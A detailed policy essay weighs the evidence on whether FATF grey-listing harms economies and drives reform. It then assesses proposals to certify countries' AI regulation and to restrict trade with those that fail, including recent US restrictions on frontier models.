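| Balakina and colleagues | 1996–2014 | Several versions of FATF's list | Capital flows, annual | No general effect |
| Nershi | 1990–2014 | 2000–2001 list | Income per head, annual | Lower in 3 of 9 |
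| Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024 article | 2000–2020 | First listings since 2010 | Four measures, quarterly or annual | No clear effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 2000–2017 | Old and new lists | Capital inflows, quarterly | Lower |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 2000–2024 | Grey-listings | Capital inflows, quarterly | Lower |

Neither the period studied nor the version of the list explains why these results differ. Kida and Paetzold combined the old and new lists and found a large loss, but Balakina and colleagues also combined versions and found none.

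Lagarda and Verastegui attribute many of the null results to annual data, which can hide a brief drop. Suppose a country normally receives $1 billion a quarter, and listing cuts this to $600 million for one quarter. The quarterly figure falls by 40 percent, but the annual total falls by only 10 percent, which is easy to miss. However, Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no effect in the quarterly data on bank liabilities, so the use of annual data cannot explain all the null results.

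A difference in what the researchers measured probably explains more. Bank liabilities and holdings of shares and bonds are amounts outstanding, built up over many years, while the studies that find harm mostly measure new money arriving in a quarter. In a hypothetical country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, where foreigners hold $40 billion of deposits, loans, shares and bonds, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for the moment of publication implies $358 million less new money each quarter. After a year, the total is $1.4 billion, or 3.6 percent, lower than it would otherwise have been. That loss is serious for the country, but a method with a margin of error of 25 or 35 percent would not detect it. The 3.6 percent is also close to the 2.9 percent fall in the comparison of all 47 listed countries, although the match is partly due to the round numbers in the example.

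Listing can also have real effects that cancel out in the average. If it drives honest business out of one country and draws secretive money into another, the mean effect can be near zero.

The findings of harm also have weaknesses. In Lagarda and Verastegui's simplest model, which adjusts only for fixed differences between countries and between quarters, the fall in inflows could be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant as they add further controls, including American interest rates. This is odd, because American rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so adjusting for each quarter should already account for them. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), which uses a similar model, cautions that a significant correlation with listing does not by itself prove an effect.

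Overall, the evidence fits a moderate loss of new money in many listed countries better than it fits no effect or a 14 percent fall in all foreign holdings there. A few countries may lose much more.

### Fear that needs no large loss

Even a moderate or doubtful loss can lead a government to reform. Suppose a finance minister thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a listing would cost her country 3 percent of its income. Her expected loss is 1 percent, so she will support any reform that costs less than that. If she succeeds, FATF never lists the country and she never learns whether her estimate was right. If she fails, FATF lists the country, and the economy then slows for some other reason, her colleagues will probably blame the listing.

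Case-Ruchala and Nance call the belief that listing causes financial harm a "rational myth", a term from sociology for a procedure that people trust because it looks rational, without checking whether it works. A German finance official told Nance that governments feared the lists, but when Nance asked for an example of the damage, he answered, "It's simply believed." None of the other officials Nance interviewed could name an economy that a listing had harmed.

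"Myth" may be too strong a word, because a minister who has read about the Bahamas can be right about the average country and still worry about her own. Fear also explains Morse's finding on bank liabilities, even if there were no actual losses, because the governments that depend most on foreign banks have the most to fear from them.

This weakens the case for learning. If governments reform because they fear losing capital, null results on capital flows don't show whether peer review persuades anyone. They count against one part of Morse's explanation, the actual withdrawal of money, but the threat of withdrawal could still explain the reforms.

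### Peer review without a list

The Basel Committee's reviews show more clearly what peer review can do alone, because RCAP grades carry no formal penalty. Members fixed many technical gaps and the committee revised its own securitisation standard, much as Nance would expect. But the EU kept the exemptions its legislators had deliberately chosen.

When a state earns fees from secrecy, the problem is more like those exemptions than a technical gap, because its officials may understand the standard and still prefer the income. The comparison is imperfect, because Basel members wrote the standards they are judged by and have large, expert staffs. Many countries on FATF's list did not write its standards and lack such staffs, so they may have more to learn and less reason to feel bound.

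### A test that could separate the explanations

FATF's October 2024 criteria happen to make a better study possible. Among countries that perform poorly, those with financial sectors above $10 billion face a much stronger threat of listing than those with smaller ones, though both groups go through peer review. Researchers could compare countries just above that threshold with countries just below it, leaving out FATF members, rich countries and the least developed countries, because other rules apply to them.

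If learning causes most of the reform, the two groups should reform at about the same pace. If the threat of listing matters, the group above the line should reform faster during the observation period, before banks have a listing to react to.

Separating the effect of real losses from that of feared ones would take a second step, using monthly records of which foreign banks closed accounts in each listed country. Some countries lose a correspondent bank through bad luck, such as when a New York bank withdraws from a whole region after a fine elsewhere. If governments that suffer such a loss reform faster than equally dependent governments that don't, actual losses are driving them. If both groups reform at the same speed, the fear of losses is enough to drive reform.

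The comparison would be less clear because few countries will fall close to the $10 billion line and FATF can still take up some smaller countries' cases. Researchers would also have to judge reform by prosecutions and seizures as well as new laws.

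## The view that lists punish weak countries and produce reform on paper

Morse and Nance disagree about why governments respond to FATF, but both consider the response worthwhile. Critics of the grey list are less sure, arguing that FATF lists weak countries and spares strong ones, that much of the harm falls on poor people and honest organisations, and that governments pass the required laws and then change little. Each criticism needs its own evidence, since a list could be unfair and still effective, or the reverse.

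### Which countries end up on the list

Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, wrote in IFC Review that more than a third of the least developed countries have been on the grey list. The United Nations puts about 45 countries in that category, so at least 15 have been listed. After the October 2026 plenary, six of the 18 countries on the list were in the category: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Least developed countries thus made up a third of the list, compared with a little over a fifth of the jurisdictions subject to FATF's standards.

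Even an impartial examiner would fail poor countries more often. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that countries with twice the income per head had average FATF grades 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a four-point scale. More populous countries also had better grades. Fixed costs probably explain much of this. A country of 200,000 people needs trained bank supervisors and specialist prosecutors, just as a country of 20 million does, but has far fewer taxpayers to pay for them.

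Favouritism is a more serious accusation. Gallant (2024) argues in *Symposium on IFFs* (illicit financial flows), an essay on South Africa's grey-listing, that FATF seems unwilling to shame its founding members. She overstates this by writing that the 2023 lists contained no developed nation. News briefs in Compliance Week's *All FATF Grey List articles* report that Croatia and Bulgaria, both EU members, joined the grey list that year. The October 2021 list included the Cayman Islands, Malta and Panama, according to bianet's *Finance watchdog FATF 'grey lists' Turkey, Turkey denounces the decision*.

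FATF has also listed five countries while they were members: Argentina, Greece, Iceland, South Africa and Turkey (twice). In 2012 it went further and threatened to open discussions on Turkey's membership unless the country passed an adequate law on terrorist financing by October (The National Interest, 2021).

But FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, nor Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong or Luxembourg. Gallant compares this record with the Financial Secrecy Index, which the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, bases on how much secrecy a place offers and how much foreign business it handles. The top five in 2022 were, in order, the United States, Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg.

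The comparison is suggestive, but the index and FATF's grades measure different things. A huge financial centre can top the index with only moderately secretive laws, because the index also counts its size. FATF's referral tests count poor grades and ignore how much money passes through a country. They also give little weight to the secrecy the index measures. The rules on who really owns a company are not among the six core Recommendations, and one low rating out of 11 outcomes does not send a country to the review group. A country can therefore let criminals hide behind anonymous companies and stay off the list if it does well enough elsewhere.

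### The American evaluation of 2026

An evaluation of the United States has now tested this arrangement. Assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and their report came out around the start of December. It rates American transparency about company ownership low and places the country in enhanced follow-up, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) adds that the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector is also weak.

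In August 2026, between the visit and the report, the American government moved further from the standard when the Treasury repealed the requirement that American companies report their owners. Foreign companies registered in the country must still report owners who are not American (Fitzgerald (2026), *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*). Kuwait, by contrast, must show that the ownership information in its company registry is accurate before it can leave the grey list.

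This doesn't prove that the assessors favoured Washington. They gave the United States the lowest grade on ownership, and Kuwait's original report had been poor in many other areas too. If there is a bias, it is in which failures count most, and FATF's members decided that by consensus.

An older experiment suggests that the choice matters. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman e-mailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and published the results in 2012. Posing as consultants, they asked for companies whose owners would be hard to trace. FATF's standards call for the owner to be identified. Firms in tax havens and developing countries asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

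Gallant's example is Canada, which FATF evaluated in 2016 and followed up on in 2021. A series of Canadian inquiries between 2017 and 2022 found rampant money laundering in British Columbia. If she is right that FATF's reviewers missed most of this, FATF's grades may be too high for rich countries, whose laws and agencies look good on inspection.

### The United Arab Emirates and Russia

FATF put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024, citing more investigations and prosecutions and more requests to foreign authorities for help. Anti-corruption campaigners objected that Dubai remained a favoured place for suspect gold, property deals and Russian money. The European Parliament was also unconvinced, and in April 2024 it blocked the Commission's attempt to take the Emirates off the EU's own list. The country stayed on that list until the summer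 of 2025.

The speed of the Emirates' removal from the grey list is, on its own, poor evidence of favouritism. It took 23 months, but Malta had needed only 12, and Algeria later needed 20. The dispute is better explained by FATF and its critics judging different things. FATF checks whether a country has completed its action plan. The Emirates' plan grew out of an evaluation published in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought a large inflow of Russian money to Dubai. FATF's standards also require countries to apply United Nations sanctions, but not the separate American and European ones that much of this money was moved to avoid. The Emirates could therefore complete its plan while the problem that most worried Europeans grew.

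FATF listed Russia in 2000, removed it in 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, saying that the war violated its principles. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on the black list. FATF has put it on neither the black list nor the grey list, so it has not called for extra checks on Russia, even though Russia's membership is suspended.

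FATF's restraint towards Russia can reasonably be defended. Its 2019 evaluation of Russia was fairly favourable, and blacklisting a country because of a war would revive the complaint that ended the list of 2000, that members name whomever they like. But FATF can list a country without a poor evaluation if its members reach consensus. Those members include China and India, both large trading partners of Russia. North Korea, which FATF has blacklisted, has no comparable support among members. The European Commission, which does not need China's or India's consent, put Russia on the EU's high-risk list in December 2025.

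### Whether the new priorities answer the charge

FATF says that grey-listing is not a punishment and that its October 2024 criteria give priority to reviewing members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors. Under its stricter test of a country's laws, 15 poor grades on the 40 Recommendations now send a country to the review group, down from 20.

Since announcing the criteria, FATF has added 12 countries to the grey list. Three are least developed countries (Angola, Laos and Nepal), two are high-income (Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands), and none is a FATF member. None of the four added in 2026 is a least developed country, but all 12 were listed after evaluations under the old rules, so these listings are not evidence for or against FATF's claim.

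The criteria also address only half of the complaint, because they let FATF spare a poor country that fails the tests but not list a powerful one that passes them. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wants FATF to apply higher standards to the financial centres that handle illicit money from around the world, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). Large members would have to agree to this, and their delays over Basel III suggest they would be reluctant to accept rules that take business from their own industries.

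### Aid and cheap loans

Poor countries depend more on donors than on private investors, so a listing could harm them most by reducing their aid. U4, a Norwegian centre that advises donors on corruption, warns that de-risking after a grey-listing can reduce aid, especially to lower-income countries.

The legal scholar Louis de Koker and two colleagues looked for the effect in World Bank data. Their study, commissioned by Germany's development agency, used annual data for 177 countries from 2000 to 2020. They split those years into four periods based on how strongly FATF worded its lists. Within each period, they compared the aid a country received at other times with the aid it received in the year it joined the list, the years it stayed on it and the year it left. They did the same for World Bank loans, including concessional loans (those with low interest and long repayment periods), and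 for many other measures.

Aid and World Bank lending tended to be lower around the time a country was listed, and in several periods they stayed lower after it left the list. But since 2016, aid has been higher than usual while countries worked through their action plans, perhaps because donors were paying for the reforms. De Koker and his colleagues worry that this money came out of budgets for other needs, such as schools or clinics, but they cannot tell from their data whether it did.

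The results are too fragile to carry much weight:

- The same weak institutions that lead FATF to list a country may lead donors to hold back, as the researchers acknowledge.
- Apart from 2007 and 2008, they made no separate adjustment for what was happening worldwide in each year. Rich countries cut aid in 2011 and 2012, when many countries were on FATF's lists, and a cut of that kind can look like an effect of listing.
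- They tested dozens of combinations and marked results as notable at confidence levels as low as 80 percent. At that level, about 20 of every 100 tests will seem to find something where nothing exists.

The team's conclusions also shifted between versions. An earlier draft, *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021), covered 173 countries up to 2019 and said the findings "should provide some comfort" to people worried about unintended harm. The final version, which added a year of data and divided the periods differently, called the fall in aid a matter of significant concern. Case-Ruchala and Nance's null result for World Bank aid is another reason for doubt.

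The evidence on trade is firmer, though it concerns evaluations and not listings. Fracassi and colleagues used the fact that FATF sets its evaluation schedule years ahead, so a country's turn has little to do with how its economy is doing. They matched each country evaluated in the round that began in 2014 with five similar countries that were not then under evaluation. Over the next four years, trade fell by 3.7 percent in the evaluated countries relative to the others. The drop was smaller where the trading partner had better controls than the evaluated country, which fits the idea that mismatched rules add to the cost of each transaction. Foreign direct investment, however, rose by 8.1 percent. An exporter pays for checks on every shipment, while an investor who builds one factory pays for them once and may value the cleaner banking system. Evaluation therefore has costs for honest traders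 but doesn't simply make a country poorer.

### Migrants' savings and charities

FATF asks governments not to let its listings disrupt remittances (the money migrants send home) or the work of honest charities. There is good evidence that banks block such payments, but much less evidence that grey-listing is the cause.

The best-known case of de-risking came in 2013, when the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms because it feared penalties under money-laundering law. The firms included Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia. Somalis abroad were sending home about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in aid, and Somalia had almost no banks to carry the money instead. FATF had not grey-listed Somalia, so although the case shows that de-risking can harm poor families, it doesn't show that a listing would add to that harm.

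Pakistan, by contrast, was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and its recorded remittances rose from about $20 billion in the fiscal year 2018 to about $31 billion in 2022. The pandemic helped, because migrants who could not travel home with cash used banks. The government's campaign against illegal money-changers, which FATF had demanded, may have helped too. Pakistan is only one country, but its case shows that remittances do not always collapse after a listing. The best general evidence of harm is Collin and colleagues' finding that listed countries received fewer payments, though they could not separate migrants' transfers from companies'.

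Charities can face trouble from banks and from their own governments. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers. The survey did not compare listed countries with others.

Turkey illustrates the other danger, that a government can present controls on its critics as something foreigners require. In December 2020, while FATF was pressing Turkey over terrorist financing, its parliament passed a law that also let the interior ministry suspend the officials of associations under investigation. Bianet reported that rights groups and the opposition said the law targeted civil society instead of money laundering. FATF grey-listed Turkey anyway, ten months after the law passed.

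FATF has since tried to prevent this. The action plans of Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya and Lebanon all require the government to supervise charities without disrupting their legitimate work, so a government that controls charities too tightly can be kept on the list. It is hard to tell from FATF's short progress statements whether officials in those countries follow this requirement.

### Laws adopted to satisfy outsiders

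In 2008, Sharman gave an influential explanation of why so many developing countries had adopted rules against money laundering. In his view, few of their governments had studied the rules and concluded that they worked. Some gave in to blacklisting or the threat of it. Others copied the rules of respectable modern states, or feared losing investors to neighbours that already had them.

A government with any of these motives gets most of what it wants on the day it passes the law. Enforcement costs money and makes enemies at home, and foreigners find it hard to observe. The easiest response is therefore paper compliance, which means adopting the required rules without changing what is done. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues wrote in 2025 of cycles of superficial compliance. In such a cycle, a government acts when assessors are due and loses interest once they have gone.

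The timing of reforms fits this description. Fracassi and colleagues converted FATF's grades for laws and institutions into points from 1 to 4. The average country gained 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years or so between an evaluation and its follow-up report, but only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. Countries improve when FATF is monitoring them closely. The average did not fall in the later period, so governments were not repealing the laws. If they relaxed, it was in enforcement, which these grades do not measure.

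FATF's own figures show a wide gap between law and practice. Its April 2022 review found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. On company ownership, about half had adequate laws, but only 9 percent were getting adequate results.

The e-mail experiment complicates the critics' case. Tax havens had been under heavier outside pressure than most rich countries, and their firms asked clients for identification more often. Pressure had apparently changed what firms did as well as the law. It may have worked there because a haven's company-formation business is small and licensed, so a few officials can supervise it, whereas prosecuting a minister's business partner takes independent courts.

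### How much criminal money the authorities seize

Critics often cite estimates that authorities take only 0.1 to 1.1 percent of the world's criminal money. Researchers reach such figures by dividing what governments report having seized or confiscated by an estimate of what criminals earn. Europol, the EU's police agency, put confiscations in the EU at about €1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, against criminal earnings of about €110 billion, which gives the 1.1 percent at the top of the range.

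The total amount laundered is mostly guesswork, because criminals hide it. An often-repeated IMF estimate from 1998 put it at 2 to 5 percent of world output. If the true amount is at the bottom of that range, the share seized is two and a half times what it would be at the top. Either way the share is tiny, which is a poor result for a system that costs banks and other firms an estimated $200 billion to $400 billion a year.

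Yet the ratio cannot show whether the rules prevent crime. Suppose that without any controls, criminals would earn €100 million a year and the police would seize €1 million, or 1 percent. New controls then make €30 million of this crime not worth committing. If the police seize €0.7 million of the remaining €70 million, the share is still 1 percent, even though crime has fallen by 30 percent. The ratio also leaves out what criminals pay launderers. If stricter banks push a launderer's fee from 5 to 15 percent, a drug dealer loses another tenth of his income, but the statistics don't count this loss as a seizure.

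None of this proves that the rules deter much crime. To find out, researchers have to compare crime in places where the rules became stricter with crime in places where they did not.

### Whether crime falls

Fracassi and colleagues made this comparison with the same matched countries they used for trade. After an evaluation, recorded money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent relative to countries that were not under evaluation. This is the best evidence against the claim that countries change only their laws, since somebody had to open those cases. The increase could still overstate the change in enforcement, because a prosecutor who knows that FATF will count laundering cases can add a laundering charge to a drug case she would have brought anyway.

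They found no measurable effect on crime itself. Recorded corruption, bribery and fraud did not change significantly, nor did drug prices, overdoses or the number of people prosecuted for human trafficking. This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Better controls can both reduce fraud and uncover more of it, so recorded fraud may stay flat. The data are noisy and cover only four years after each evaluation. Criminals may also move their money to a laxer country, which would help the evaluated country but not the world as a whole. Better banking rules in one country would barely affect a global price such as that of cocaine.

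Narrower studies can measure criminals' behavior more directly. Fracassi and colleagues cite research finding that stricter enforcement in Colombia led criminal businesses to deposit less in banks. The banks then lent less to unrelated firms, so the rules changed what criminals did but also hurt bystanders.

*Does blacklisting cause a boomerang effect in combating illicit financial flows?* (Yeo, Ahizi and Coulibaly, 2023) matched listed countries with similar unlisted ones among 118 developing jurisdictions from 2009 to 2017, and found that the illicit share of capital inflows rose by about 6 percentage points after listing. Part of that rise could come from a loss of honest money. If a country receives $20 million of dirty money and $80 million of honest money, and a listing scares off $23 million of the honest money, the dirty share rises from 20 to 26 percent even though the amount of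 dirty money is unchanged. But the paper also reports an increase in illicit inflows equal to 0.7 percent of GDP, which a loss of honest money cannot explain. This fits Masciandaro's suggestion that a listing can advertise secrecy. The result depends on estimates of flows that nobody observes directly. It also assumes that the matched countries were on similar paths before listing, but FATF may have listed the ones where laundering was already growing.

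FATF answers the charge that countries comply only on paper by saying that it now grades results, using 11 outcomes added in the evaluation round that began in 2014. But governments can produce results selectively, by convicting many small offenders and leaving the well-connected alone. To prevent this, FATF asks for cases "in line with" a country's main risks, and assessors have to judge whether ten convictions of street dealers count for less than one of a corrupt official.

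## The proposal that governments certify each other's AI regulation and restrict trade with those that fail

FATF and the Basel Committee grade countries, not individual banks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing the same for AI, through jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify countries based on how well they regulate their AI developers, instead of certifying each developer. Members would ban imports of AI products from countries that failed, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

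No such organization exists, but governments have since used several of the tools it would need, often for purposes other than raising lagging safety standards.

### What a country would have to do

The proposal covers civilian AI, so it leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The organization would write minimum standards together with national regulators. It would then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country would have to license three things:

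- Models that take more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Before starting, the developer would tell its national regulator about its training method, data and hardware. The developer or an outside firm would also assess the risks to society.
- Companies that train such models. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
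- Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

If a company in Lyon wanted to train a model above the threshold, a French regulator would study its plans and grant or refuse the licence. The international organization would examine the regulator, not the company. If France failed the examination, every French developer, however careful, would lose access to members' markets. French developers would then have good reason to lobby for better regulation, as Morse thinks banks do in a grey-listed country.

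Trager and colleagues prefer to certify countries rather than developers, mainly because inspectors who visit developers could steal their secrets. A national regulator can also act faster than an international body that has to refer each violation to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. For countries that can't afford a capable regulator, the certifying organization would offer to monitor companies itself and leave the penalties to the government.

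### Making every member enforce

When a country bars a laggard's products, its own companies lose suppliers and customers, while the gain in safety goes to everyone. Every government would therefore prefer that others impose the restrictions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned of a related loss when the United States began limiting the release and export of frontier models, since Chinese rivals could pick up the foreign sales.

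Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should keep its certificate only if its laws restrict AI trade with uncertified countries. A government that didn't restrict this trade would become uncertified and face the same restrictions.

Suppose the organization has five members, one with a large market (A) and four with smaller ones (B to E). A sixth country, F, fails certification. Shutting F out would cost B $3 billion a year, and B's ban alone would hardly change F's behaviour. If enforcement is voluntary, B saves the $3 billion by doing nothing. If it is compulsory, B loses its certificate and its AI trade with the other members unless it enforces the ban. That trade is worth $5.5 billion a year ($4 billion with A and $500 million with each of C, D and E), so B enforces the ban. Compulsory enforcement would therefore make punishment the default, and governments would have to organise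 to avoid it, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. Trager and colleagues note that a similar requirement has succeeded in parts of shipping regulation. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

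Members still have to agree that F has failed before the rule applies, so a government that fears the cost of a ban can try to avoid it by arguing for a passing grade. FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, even though grey-listing doesn't require anyone to stop trading with the listed country. Automatic penalties could make members even more reluctant to fail a large economy. The Basel Committee probably found it easier to mark down the EU in 2014 because no member had to act on the result.

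### What comes from finance, aviation and shipping

The plan combines features of FATF and two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO):

| Organization | What it examines in each country | Who imposes penalties | What a failing country can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Laws against money laundering and their results | Mostly banks and investors, for their own reasons | Foreign payments and investment |
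| ICAO | Oversight of airlines and airports | Other countries' aviation authorities | Its airlines' right to fly there |
| IMO | Application of shipping rules | Other countries' ports | Entry for its ships, or time lost to inspections |
| Proposed AI organization | AI regulation and the capacity to enforce it | Member governments, under their own laws | AI sales and supplies of chips |

Trager and colleagues take from FATF the idea of grading results as well as laws, citing its 11 immediate outcomes as a model. They base their penalties on those in aviation and shipping. The American aviation regulator checks whether foreign governments oversee their airlines to ICAO's standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government doesn't. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the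 United States went there to train staff.

In banking, the Basel Committee's grades are separate from the Federal Reserve's entry test for foreign banks. Under the proposed AI organization, a country's grade would determine its access to every member's market.

Customs officers would find AI harder to stop than aircraft. An airliner has its registration painted on the fuselage, but officers can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues want importers to track AI through the whole supply chain, as certified timber merchants do with wood, but they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers can't control who uses a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing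 them.

The record of the older regimes supports the proposal less than it suggests. The proposal cites a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even as passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But engines, navigation and weather forecasts also improved in those 75 years, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. The proposal also cites the growing share of countries that comply with FATF's Recommendations, but that share measures whether countries adopt the rules, not their results.

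### Other plans that borrow from FATF or Basel

Ho and colleagues had published a looser version a month earlier, and three of its authors also worked on the certification plan. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They named FATF, ICAO and the IAEA as precedents. They left open how to persuade countries to take part, which the later paper proposes to do by making trade conditional.

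*The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, by Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit group, focuses on how FATF grew beyond the G7 to include China and Saudi Arabia. He hopes the G7's Hiroshima AI Process can spread in the same way. The G7 launched this process in May 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct for developers that October. Shankar compares national AI safety institutes to the financial intelligence units that made FATF's standards workable, and he also recommends regional bodies.

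Shankar doubts that FATF's lists would transfer easily to AI. The equivalent would be to limit a country's access to advanced models or to the cloud computing that runs them. He thinks the G7 would first have to align its own policies on AI and data protection. His plan would spread standards and expertise sooner than penalties.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, turns to Basel. Banks with riskier assets need more capital, and he wants developers with riskier models to need stronger safeguards. His system covers models that companies use internally, which often come before public releases and face less regulation. The first of its three measures is "effective compute-at-risk":

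ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous model so far, and R is its reach into other systems relative to the most widely used model so far, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.4 scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 32. If the company connects it to enough other systems to double R, the score rises to 64 and the model must have tighter safeguards.

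The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count in full if the testers can see the model's internals, but as 200 if they can only send it prompts. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations. A poor result on any of the three would mean larger "buffers", such as isolating the model from networks, slowing its deployment or bringing in independent auditors.

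Mehta suggests pressing lagging countries through a public dashboard of their progress and a link to export controls. But he assumes that major developers will comply, and leaves those that refuse for later work. He also concedes that AI has no market in which business partners continuously reprice a developer's risk. If so, publishing poor scores would not trigger the market enforcement that Morse describes in finance. His scheme is therefore more useful for measuring laggards than for pressing them.

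The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, prefers a system centred on the United Nations. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws lessons from the IAEA, the World Trade Organization (WTO), ICAO and the IMO, among others, but its table of models omits FATF and the Basel Committee. The paper criticises export controls as a way for some countries to seek strategic advantage. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, but states that the results should not be read as a ranking. The conference therefore avoids the public judgement of countries that FATF uses as its first step in applying pressure.

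### Levers that governments have already used

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both from all users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the government acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Fable 5 returned to general use, and Mythos 5 returned to a group of government-approved American organizations.

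The order responded to a real safety concern, but unlike a country on a FATF list, Anthropic had not fallen below a published standard and had no action plan to complete. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it came after release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model.

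The order may have influenced OpenAI, which it did not name. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its rival. The threat of grey-listing works in a similar way on countries that FATF has not yet listed. But OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government, so it might have agreed to the limited release without the order.

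Chip export controls are the closest existing measure to the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose, but they serve a different aim. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them to China, mainly to limit its military and technological power. China can't get these controls lifted by regulating its AI developers better, so the controls give it no reason to. In 2025 the Trump administration also rescinded a rule that would have capped chip exports to many other countries, saying it "stifled American innovation".

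The European Union uses market access more directly for safety. Under its AI Act, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine those that refuse. The act applies to each developer individually, wherever it is based, so a careful company is not penalized for its government's failings. But, as Mehta notes, the act largely does not cover tools that a company builds purely for its own use.

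American states have also set standards for developers. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York will do so from January 2027 for those with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These state laws do aim at safety laggards, but they rely on publicity and modest fines. The federal government has used much stronger measures, but without a public standard.

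### Agreeing on a minimum

Trager and colleagues intend their system for cases where governments already agree on minimum standards. In 2026 the United States, which has the leading developers, would not meet the standards they sketch, because it has no law requiring licences for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review and said explicitly that it did not create mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, he could not have imposed licensing by order without a basis in statute.

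Many other countries would struggle too. The World Internet Conference found most of the 24 countries it studied weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. An organization that graded results strictly would therefore have few members at first. To admit most countries, it would have to accept rules that exist mainly on paper. A staged system might help. The Federal Reserve took a similar approach when it offered a branch licence to Chinese banks whose home supervision was still improving.

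Even a simple numerical threshold is hard to settle. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to build a model to a tenth, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take 3 × 10²³ and fall below the threshold, although it would be just as capable. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run with little extra computation. Tech Policy Press therefore recommends using computation only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. Trager and colleagues expect to adjust the threshold over time.

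### Keeping secrets from inspectors

To adjust the limit well, the organization would need to know how efficient the best algorithms are. A developer that found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation would not want foreign officials to learn about it, and neither would its government. Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets.

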